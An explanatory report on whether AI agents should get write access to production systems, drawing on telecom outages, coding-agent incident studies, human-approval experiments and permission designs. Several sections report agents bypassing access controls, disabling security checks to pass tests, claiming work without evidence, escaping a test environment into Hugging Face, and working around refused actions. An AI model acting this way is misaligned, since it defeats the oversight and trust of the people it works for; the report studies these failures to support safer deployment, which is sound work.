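On 8 July 2022, staff at the Canadian operator Rogers were upgrading its core network. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecoms regulator, explains that they deleted a filter to tidy up the settings on some routers. The filter had limited how much routing information those routers passed on. Within two minutes, the extra routing information began to overwhelm the core.

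More than 12 million Rogers customers lost service, and the company took about 26 hours to restore it fully. Mobile phones, home phones and internet connections all failed because they shared the same core network. Many customers couldn't reach emergency services because their phones didn't switch to another company's network while Rogers' masts were still transmitting.

Rogers had divided the upgrade into seven phases and originally rated it high-risk. After the earlier phases succeeded, an algorithm changed the sixth phase's rating to low-risk, so staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior people.

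Google and Microsoft also use past success to decide when an agent may act alone. That is reasonable when the next action closely resembles the previous ones, but Rogers' sixth phase included a dangerous change that the earlier successful phases hadn't tested. Similarly, hundreds of good radio corrections would be little evidence that an agent can safely edit core routes.

Xona Partners conclude that an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the failure. Such a limit would work whether a person or an agent deleted the filter.

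### Optus, September 2025

The Australian operator Optus had a smaller but deadly outage on 18 September 2025. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) summarises the independent review that Optus's board commissioned from Kerry Schott. Optus had asked its contractor, Nokia, to upgrade 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades had gone well. For the sixteenth, staff took a gateway out of service without redirecting its traffic. iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia* confirms that they should have redirected the traffic first.

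Ordinary calls soon took another route, but most calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, did not. The fault lasted almost 14 hours. Only 150 of 605 attempted emergency calls connected, according to an account of the review published by TelSoc, an Australian telecoms society. In *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Chisholm, a senior government official, linked the failure to three deaths.

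The review found at least ten mistakes. Nokia had rated the work as having "no impact", so it avoided a deeper engineering review, and three reviewers missed that the procedure didn't redirect traffic. Staff dismissed early alarms as a normal result of the work. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in particular states. Between 10:13 am and 2:11 pm, five customers reported that they couldn't reach Triple Zero, but call centre staff escalated none of the reports. Service returned within minutes after Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 pm.

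An agent that could undo a change in a minute would have helped only if it had also been checking emergency calls in each state. If it had checked only ordinary calls, it would have seen them recover and probably concluded that the change had worked.

Schott blamed a lack of care and of "disciplined adherence to procedure". Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer correctly followed a procedure that colleagues had chosen and reviewed. An agent that followed the same instructions perfectly would have cut off the same calls. To prevent the outage, it would have had to notice that none of the six previous upgrades of this type had involved locking a gateway, and stop to ask why this one did.

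One engineer chose to isolate the equipment as a precaution. Optus had also shortened a timer from 600 seconds to 10 seconds so that certain phones could retry failed emergency calls more easily. During the outage, the shorter setting seems to have made it harder for phones to switch to another network. Both decisions were meant to reduce risk, so telling an agent to "be careful" might not have prevented either.

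In July 2026, Australia's communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its emergency call obligations. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total.

### When a change blocks its own repair

Optus could restore service quickly because Nokia's engineers could still reach the gateway. Rogers' engineers had lost access to much of their equipment because they managed the network through the same core that had failed. They also relied on Rogers for phone and internet service, so the company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors.

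Some staff had to travel to the routers. They couldn't see the error logs at first, and took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Optus had a similar problem in an earlier outage, in November 2023, that affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers. About 100 devices at 14 sites needed a manual reboot, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

An agent can cut itself off in the same way. RAN Guardian, for example, uses several Google Cloud services. Adjusting five masts is unlikely to break the operator's connection to Google, but a bad change to core routes could. The agent might then be unable to send the command to fix the fault, even if it had identified the right repair.

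Xona Partners recommend managing equipment through a separate network, with a backup connection from another operator. Many routers can also restore their old settings automatically if no one confirms the new ones within a set time, such as ten minutes. If a change cuts off the person or agent that made it, the confirmation never arrives and the router reverts. At Rogers, an automatic rollback could have restored the filter within minutes, although the crashed core routers would still have had to recover.

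Restoring service too quickly can cause another failure, because millions of phones may try to reconnect at once. Rogers limited how fast phones could reconnect, and an agent responsible for rollback would need to do the same.

### Whether an AI agent has caused an outage

No public telecoms outage appears to have been traced to an AI agent. The official accounts of the Rogers and Optus outages describe changes made by people and failures of conventional equipment. In a Telstra outage in 2026, 604 emergency calls encountered an error. Telstra told the Australian Senate that it had been warned about a timing-related software issue, according to *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*, a press release from The Nationals, a political party.

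In *Eight outages in six days*, Nandlall (2026) examines a run of failures in November 2026 at Microsoft, Apple, the US aviation regulator and elsewhere. He considers possible causes including a coordinated attack and the faster pace of software changes. If AI is helping engineers make those changes faster, it could contribute to outages even when no agent has write access to a network.

The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because few agents can change networks alone and those that can may be limited to local settings. An agent's role in an outage could also be hard to establish. Rogers had made several changes on the night of its outage and struggled to decide which one to reverse. If agents made hundreds of changes in a night, investigators would need a reliable record of each one to find the cause.

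## How often agents make harmful changes, compared with people

People also damage the systems they work on, as the Rogers and Optus outages show. A company deciding whether to give an agent write access needs to know whether the agent would do more harm than the employees who make the changes now. Researchers have collected hundreds of incidents involving agents, but nobody counted the jobs that went well, so the rate of harm can't be calculated from them. It can be calculated from a few other studies, but none of them gave agents and people the same work.

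### What goes wrong with coding agents

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) has the most detailed collection of safety failures. It draws on 16,586 issues, mostly bug reports and complaints, from the GitHub pages of 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety problems, leaving 789. Three people read those and confirmed that 547 described real failures during ordinary work.

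Agents ignored an explicit instruction or constraint in 221 incidents, the most common failure. They destroyed data or code in 134 incidents and got around access controls in 100. In 86, an agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. One incident could count in several categories.

Al Hasan and Biswas scored each incident's severity from 1 to 5. A trivial style problem scored 1, and code that was merely harder to maintain scored 2. Silent damage, such as an agent disabling security checks to get past a failing test, scored 3. A severe failure that took a lot of manual work to repair scored 4, and immediate, irreversible harm scored 5. They rated 176 incidents 4 (high) and 150 incidents 5 (critical), together nearly 60% of the total.

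Some of those top scores may be too high, because users often report a loss before they know whether they can recover from it. The first public account of the PocketOS deletion also described a loss that turned out to be temporary.

Financial loss occurred in 48 of the 547 incidents. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a $375-a-month database meant for large companies and duplicated other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Al Hasan and Biswas blame the financial losses mainly on agents ordering more computing resources than they needed, but put only two incidents in that category, so most of the 48 probably had other causes.

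They also link write access to severe failure. Fixing bugs and setting up or configuring systems accounted for over 65% of the incidents. About two thirds of the failures in these tasks scored 4 or 5. More than half of the failures in writing documentation or optimising code scored 3 or less.

Incident counts for each kind of task are weak evidence for this link, because people may use coding agents most often to fix bugs. The severity scores are better evidence, since they don't depend on how often people assign each task. But documentation and optimisation usually involve changing files too, so the scores don't cleanly compare agents with and without write access. They do fit the more modest claim that an agent can do more damage to a system's configuration than to its help pages.

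### Incidents that users post online

In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London instead used posts on X to look for "scheming", meaning an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users don't share. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

Researchers collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI misbehaviour or a shocked reaction to AI, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. One language model filtered out most of the posts, and another, Claude Opus 4.6, gave each of the remaining 183,420 a score out of 9. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents that scored at least 5, covering the five months to 12 March 2026.

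Not all of these incidents were harmful changes, since a chatbot's lie could also count as an incident. Nearly three quarters got the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about the user's account.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 at the start of the period to 319 at the end. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only by a factor of 1.7, so more talk about AI misbehaviour doesn't explain the increase. Greater use of agents might explain it. Codex, for example, gained users quickly in early 2026.

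The centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July, almost double June's total. If the observatory still counts in the same way, the monthly number of cases fell by about half after the month to 12 March, then returned to a similar level in July.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera reports 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in making such damage look common.

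### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

We'd need to know how many jobs the agents did to turn the 547 coding failures into a rate. If the agents did a million jobs, the reported failures come to about one in 1,800. If they did 100 million, it's about one in 180,000. The 547 failures make up 3.3% of the complaints filed as GitHub issues, so that percentage isn't a failure rate per job.

People are also more likely to report some failures than others. A developer has good reason to post about a vanished database, but probably not about a wrong setting they spotted and corrected. The OECD's monitor finds incidents through news articles, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so a failure must also interest a journalist to appear there. The monitor has a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026),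 for the observatory's 300 or more July cases, which shows how much a total can depend on what counts as an incident.

Companies may not disclose their failures or may not know about them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, one of which had gone undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of its own, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

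These disclosures may be a small part of what the companies know. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many of those may have been harmless.

The share of outages caused by human error would have the same problem as these lists. Suppose people make 99,000 changes to a network in a year and cause 70 outages, while agents make 1,000 changes and cause two. People cause 97% of the outages, but the agents cause nearly three times as many per change.

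### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence with a known total comes from a mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

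He and colleagues found that the share of changes that developers reversed fell slightly across the company and didn't rise among individual developers after they started using AI. This suggests that AI didn't make the changes much worse. They estimate that AI use was associated with 1.8 times as many changes per developer and 1.4 times as many reversals.

He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with their own earlier records and with colleagues who didn't use it. The result is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show how agents acting alone compare with people, because the developers directed the AI, and colleagues or automated reviewers checked much of its work. Developers may also have kept the riskiest changes for themselves.

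Someone also has to notice a problem before reversing a change, and people were checking less of the code. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations, where people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

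Developers can also correct a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. In a study by He and colleagues, the author of an AI-written change was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature over the next two weeks. But the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same code, and their measures leave out outages.

Code is also unusually easy to reverse. An agent that deletes a customer database or emails the wrong person can do serious harm without adding to the number of reversed code changes. The company's record is therefore weak evidence of how often agents cause harm in mailboxes or personnel systems.

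### Harmful actions that were not slips

Some agents have done harm by deliberately going beyond their task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In October, the UK AI Security Institute reported on another July test, in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent.

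In its original account, UK AISI reported 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so counting all 19 separately would exaggerate how often something went wrong. These were cybersecurity tests, which give an agent more occasion to attack someone than a task like sorting invoices does.

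METR also keeps a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involve both overreach and deception. When agents conceal harmful changes, their error rate looks lower than it is, which distorts the comparison with people.

### Rates from tests and monitoring

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) measured how often agents break important instructions when doing so offers a shortcut. The researchers ran ten models 168 times each on command-line tasks, varying conditions such as the stakes, the agent's permissions and whether it could finish the task honestly. The agents took a forbidden shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. This rate depends on the mix of conditions tested, and everyday work may offer far fewer such shortcuts.

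Monitoring of real work has produced a much lower figure. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI used a model to review tens of millions of coding jobs that agents did inside the company. The model raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level.

| Source | What it counts | Total | Rate |
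|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Runs with actions beyond the test's limits | 122 runs | 8.2% |
| *Instrumental Choices* | Runs with a forbidden shortcut | 1,680 runs | 5.1% |
| Ellis | Moderate alerts | Tens of millions of jobs | Below 0.01% |

The last two rates differ by a factor of more than 500, partly because one comes from situations designed to tempt the agent and the other from ordinary work. The monitor looked for signs of misaligned behaviour, so it could miss accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong file by mistake.

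A low rate of harmful changes in one model may not carry over to a new one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to the model while it added tests and monitoring.

Some tests report far higher rates because they measure something different. AgentHarm, for example, measures how often agents carry out explicitly harmful requests, such as committing fraud, rather than how often they cause harm while following legitimate instructions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 48% to 55% of the AgentHarm tasks, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

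*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) argues that testers can't certify an agent by running each task once, because the same agent may do damage on one attempt and not on the next. If an agent does damage in 5% of its attempts at a task, a tester who runs the task five times has a 77% chance of seeing no damage. The tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### What a fair comparison would need

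A fair test would give agents and people the same tasks and permissions, but companies tend to start agents on routine work. An agent that restarts test servers may therefore have a better record than an engineer who edits core network routes, even if the engineer is more careful.

Comparisons can also mislead when agents and people have different permissions. If an agent isn't permitted to delete anything, the lack of deletions shows that the company chose its permissions well, not that the agent would have avoided deleting things. Conversely, an engineer who must get a colleague's approval may look safer than an agent that can act alone.

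The comparison should also include how much harm each error does. Suppose people and agents each make 1,000 changes. The people make ten harmful ones, which cost $500 each to fix. The agents make only four, but one of those destroys a database and costs $50,000. The agents make fewer than half as many harmful changes but do about ten times as much damage. A company would have to assess each loss after trying to recover from it to compare the costs accurately.

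Such a test would need many tasks because harmful changes are rare. If people make a harmful change in 1% of tasks and agents in 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 tasks from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each task took an hour, the human group's tasks would take one engineer more than a year. With rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, researchers would need about 23,500 tasks from each group.

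A large company could avoid most of this cost by using work it already has to do. It could randomly assign routine, reversible changes to an agent or an engineer with the same access, then have someone who doesn't know which of them made each change judge whether it did harm. This would give a reliable answer for routine changes, but the company couldn't responsibly run the same experiment with irreversible ones, which the two views disagree about most.

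## Whether people stop a harmful action in time

A person can stop an agent's harmful proposal before it takes effect only if the agent's software gives them the chance to refuse it. They then have to recognise the danger and say no.

### Forms of human approval

Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves each action. Claude Code worked roughly this way by default until August 2026, asking before it ran a command or changed a file. A company can instead require approval only for risky actions, such as payments and deletions, but then a person or program has to decide which actions are risky. It can also let the agent act freely while someone watches and can interrupt it. OpenAI designed Watch Mode to make sure the user was watching. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation while it was logged into something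 sensitive, such as a bank account.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems in use or on trial, 68% of which took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams often deliberately gave up some capability to keep an agent under control. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates. Richards and colleagues' GitHub logs show that coding agents often run much longer.

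### Whether the agent asks

OpenAI trains its agents to ask before certain actions. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this figure an underestimate because the test had flaws. The agent did better on the most serious actions, asking every time before making a payment or changing who could open a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message.

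A year later the scores had barely changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports confirmation scores for its main model, Sol, of 0.98 for payments, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 in general. An agent that made 50 payments a month and failed to ask for confirmation 2% of the time would make about one unapproved payment a month.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how an agent behaves when given a confirmation policy, meaning instructions about when to ask for confirmation. The tests used realistic workplace software, with deliberately ambiguous requests and confusing permissions.

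| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy more than halved the older model's failures but made little difference to the newer model's, which were fewer to begin with. Some of the remaining failures may be impossible to fix with any such policy, because an agent that doesn't recognise an action as risky has no reason to ask about it.

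An agent may also wrongly treat an action as already permitted. OpenAI gave Dots a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without the user saying so. The agent moderately overstepped its limits in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of these cases caused severe harm, but people leave Dots running for far more than a dozen tasks.

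### How much a person can read

Suppose an agent proposes 120 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to read each request properly. Reading them all takes the whole hour. If the person can spare only 20 minutes, they can read 40 requests, or a third. In general, someone who has T seconds can properly read a share T / (n × s) of n requests that take s seconds each, up to 100%.

| What needs approval | Requests an hour | Time to read them properly | Share read in 20 minutes |
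|---|---|---|---|
| Every action by one agent | 120 | 1 hour | 33% |
| Every action by four agents | 480 | 4 hours | 8% |
| The riskiest 5% of actions by four agents | 24 | 12 minutes | 100% |

The person may still answer every request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people took about eight seconds per request. At that speed, someone could approve all 120 requests in 16 minutes, and the log would list 120 approvals whether or not they had read them.

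*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited. In its example, a reviewer who gets five requests reads each one carefully, while a reviewer on the three-hundredth keeps clicking "Approve". The paper models reviewers rather than testing real ones, but it supports asking them only about risky actions.

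More time to review an action doesn't help if the approval request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which the reviewer would have to open the script to see.

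### Whether reviewers spot a dangerous request

The most direct way to test human approval is to hide a bad request among good ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

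The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check missed.

Even an agent that always asks for approval therefore provides little protection if people approve dangerous requests this often. If an agent asks before 98% of dangerous actions and the user refuses 13.6% of those requests, the user stops about 13% of the actions.

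The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working on someone else's project and had nothing to lose. Those who had already seen 50 prompts may also have been people who click quickly, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result and doesn't report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in the experiment. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for low motivation to explain fully, and testers didn't need specialist knowledge of the project to refuse a clearly dangerous command.

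Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings and the two groups may have done different work. In August, Anthropic made the check the default on several subscription plans, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

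People did much better in Yan's experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated agent as it handled a day of email, travel and errands. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these seven on average.

They had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. There were only 18 requests, over a third of them were suspect, and each described the action in plain language. Even so, 12 of the 34 people in this group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete. Some of the other extra actions were arguably helpful, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved.

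In another group, a model screened the actions first and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time. An automated check that refers suspicious actions to a person may therefore stop fewer of them than one that blocks them outright, though blocking also stops actions the user would have wanted.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison with the other groups isn't fully randomized.

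These experiments strengthen both Anthropic's objection to mandatory approval and the case for denying agents the most dangerous permissions.

### Fading attention or better aim

As people gain experience with an agent, they more often let it act without approval, but they also interrupt it more often. In the usage study described earlier, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The study also measured how often users interrupted a turn, which is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

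People are also less involved in harder work. Among calls through Anthropic's API, 87% of those for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits because of the classification errors described earlier.

People may fail to stop a harmful action because their attention fades. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation wears down the skills people need to oversee it. They draw on a 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They recommend adding pauses that make people think, rotating reviewers, and training reviewers to recognise fatigue.

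Anthropic interprets the same figures as a change in users' strategy rather than a loss of attention. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, which supports this interpretation. However, they may reject a plan because it's poorly designed rather than dangerous.

The rise in interruptions isn't strong evidence that users are watching closely either. Users who approve each action can refuse at the prompt, so once they stop approving each one, they have to interrupt instead. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct the agent (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include preventing harm, although some corrections may have done so. New users also start with approval switched on, so some of the change may be people finding the setting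 they prefer.

Reviews of finished code suggest that people's attention fades over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents proposed in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

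*Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study by Salerno, Gao and colleagues, suggests that both readings are partly right. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

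But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and many would refuse some requests altogether.

| Permission | Would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights | 56.1% |
| Deletion | 23.4% |

The volunteers were describing their own habits, and people probably overestimate how carefully they read. Saving attention for alarming requests also works only if people recognise those requests, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that should have alarmed them.

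Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on using another method. OpenAI tested how its models respond when an automated reviewer refuses an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

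### Whether there is time to interrupt

To interrupt a harmful action, a person has to be watching at the right moment. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupt or redirect an agent as it works, but 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring. A typical Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but few people will watch a screen through the longest ones. According to Anthropic, the top 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

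If a user checks on an agent every ten minutes, they have a 20% chance of checking during a harmful action that takes two minutes, and a 1.5% chance of checking during a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS. The user also has to understand what is happening, and the agent has to stop, which OpenClaw didn't do when Summer Yue told it to.

Interrupting works better when the harm builds up slowly. An agent that sends ten wrong invoices a minute needs 100 minutes to send 1,000. A user who checks every ten minutes and spots the mistake at the first check can stop the agent after at most 100 invoices.

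## Whether narrow permissions and recovery limit the damage

A user who isn't watching an agent can't interrupt it, but a company can still limit what the agent can do and keep copies of whatever it changes. People who would let agents make changes rely heavily on these two safeguards. If the safeguards work, even a careless or hijacked agent does little damage, and staff can repair it.

### Credentials for one task

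The narrowest credential works for one task in one environment and expires when the task should be finished. For example, an agent repairing a test database could get a password that opens only that database and stops working after an hour. If the agent tries to change the live database by mistake, the password won't work. A token with similar limits would have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

A narrow credential doesn't prevent mistakes within the task. An agent that updates live customer records needs permission to change them, so it can also enter the wrong address. A narrow credential also doesn't stop the agent from using a more powerful one it finds elsewhere.

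Permissions can also be too narrow. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak checks whether the limits on an agent are too loose or too tight, and a setup passes only if it meets every condition. A company could do this by trying the actions the agent shouldn't be able to take, then the ones it needs for its work. For example, if an agent moving customer records to a new database can delete the old records but not write the new ones, a restriction meant to protect the data could cause its loss.

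More often, an agent with too little access gets stuck, like the AWS agent that diagnosed a missing firewall rule but couldn't restore it. Staff may then give the agent an administrator's password, which leaves it with far more access than it needed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the central challenge in controlling an agent as finding the tightest limits that still let it do its job.

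A company can also give an agent separate identities for reading and writing. The agent investigates with the read-only identity and receives the write identity only when it has a specific change to make. If it opens a malicious web page while investigating, it can't change anything then. But the malicious text may still be in the conversation when the agent gets write access, and could influence the change it makes. This also fails if the agent can open the file where the company keeps the credential for the write identity.

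Dividing work among several agents doesn't necessarily limit what they can do together. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. Together they can do a job that none of them could do alone, so the company has to check their combined permissions.

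### Twelve classes of action

A company needs a list of the actions an agent might take before it can set sensible permissions. Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and colleagues propose twelve classes of action, graded by how reversible and consequential they are. A bank would state which classes of action each agent may and may not take.

The table applies the classes to an imaginary agent that deals with stolen bank cards. The ratings come from Hsu and colleagues, while the examples and permissions are illustrations.

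| Class | What the agent might do | Reversibility | Possible permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: Read | Look up the customer's payments | Not applicable | This customer only |
| A2: Analyse | Pick out suspicious payments | Not applicable | Allow |
| A3: Draft | Write a reply for staff to check | Full | Allow |
| A4: Recommend | Suggest a refund | Full | Allow |
| A5: Write internally | Add a note to the case | Reversible | Allow, but keep earlier versions |
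| A6: Commit internally | Close the case | Semi-reversible | Allow if staff can reopen it |
| A7: Communicate externally | Email the customer | Hard to reverse | Standard messages to the address on file |
| A8: Make a limited transaction | Block the card | Partial | The reported card only |
| A9: Move funds | Pay the refund | Irreversible | Small sums, up to a daily limit |
| A10: File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect | Draft only |
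| A11: Change access or infrastructure | Raise its own refund limit | Irreversible, and increases other risks | Refuse |
| A12: Delegate | Start another agent and give it access | Increases other risks | Refuse |

An action with a higher number doesn't always need a stricter rule. Blocking a card (A8) is easier to undo than sending an email (A7), and more urgent, because a thief may be using the card. The bank could reasonably let the agent block the card at once but make it wait before closing the case.

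The classes also don't measure the size of an action. A $20 refund and a $20 million wire transfer both belong to A9. The "irreversible" rating for A11 needs some interpretation. An administrator can usually change a permission back in a minute, but can't undo whatever someone did with the extra access in the meantime.

The rating for reading doesn't account for data leaks or theft. Hsu and colleagues consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky, judged by type of action alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that access to sensitive data can raise the risk considerably. A1 may be one of the more dangerous classes for a mail agent, which reads private messages alongside text from strangers.

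The list has no class for physical actions such as mixing chemicals, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to adapt the details for fields outside finance.

A list of permitted actions is useful only if it matches the agent's real access. Under the proposal, the bank would compare its written policy with the credential the agent holds, and record a conflict if the policy allows only reading but the credential also allows writing. Allowing the agent to take more consequential kinds of action would normally cancel the earlier assessment.

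Jarmak would likewise expand an agent's authority within one class of action at a time, without counting good results in one class as evidence about another. Under this rule, a thousand accurate case notes would not justify letting the stolen-card agent pay refunds. Before its 2022 outage, Rogers did count earlier successes as evidence about a different kind of change.

### Separating proposal from execution

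*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent that can propose actions but can't carry them out. The language model runs in one process and sends each proposed action to another process, which checks it and either executes or refuses it. Fixed rules settle most cases, and a classifier or a second language model handles those that need more judgement. The agent can't change these checks. The software also labels sensitive data, so it can detect if an agent reads a password file and then tries to send the contents to a website.

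Fokou tested the checks by assuming that an attacker had already taken over the model and sending harmful actions directly to the checking process. With the default settings, the software blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%) and refused no legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280. Safety instructions in the model's prompt would have blocked none, because the test didn't use the model.

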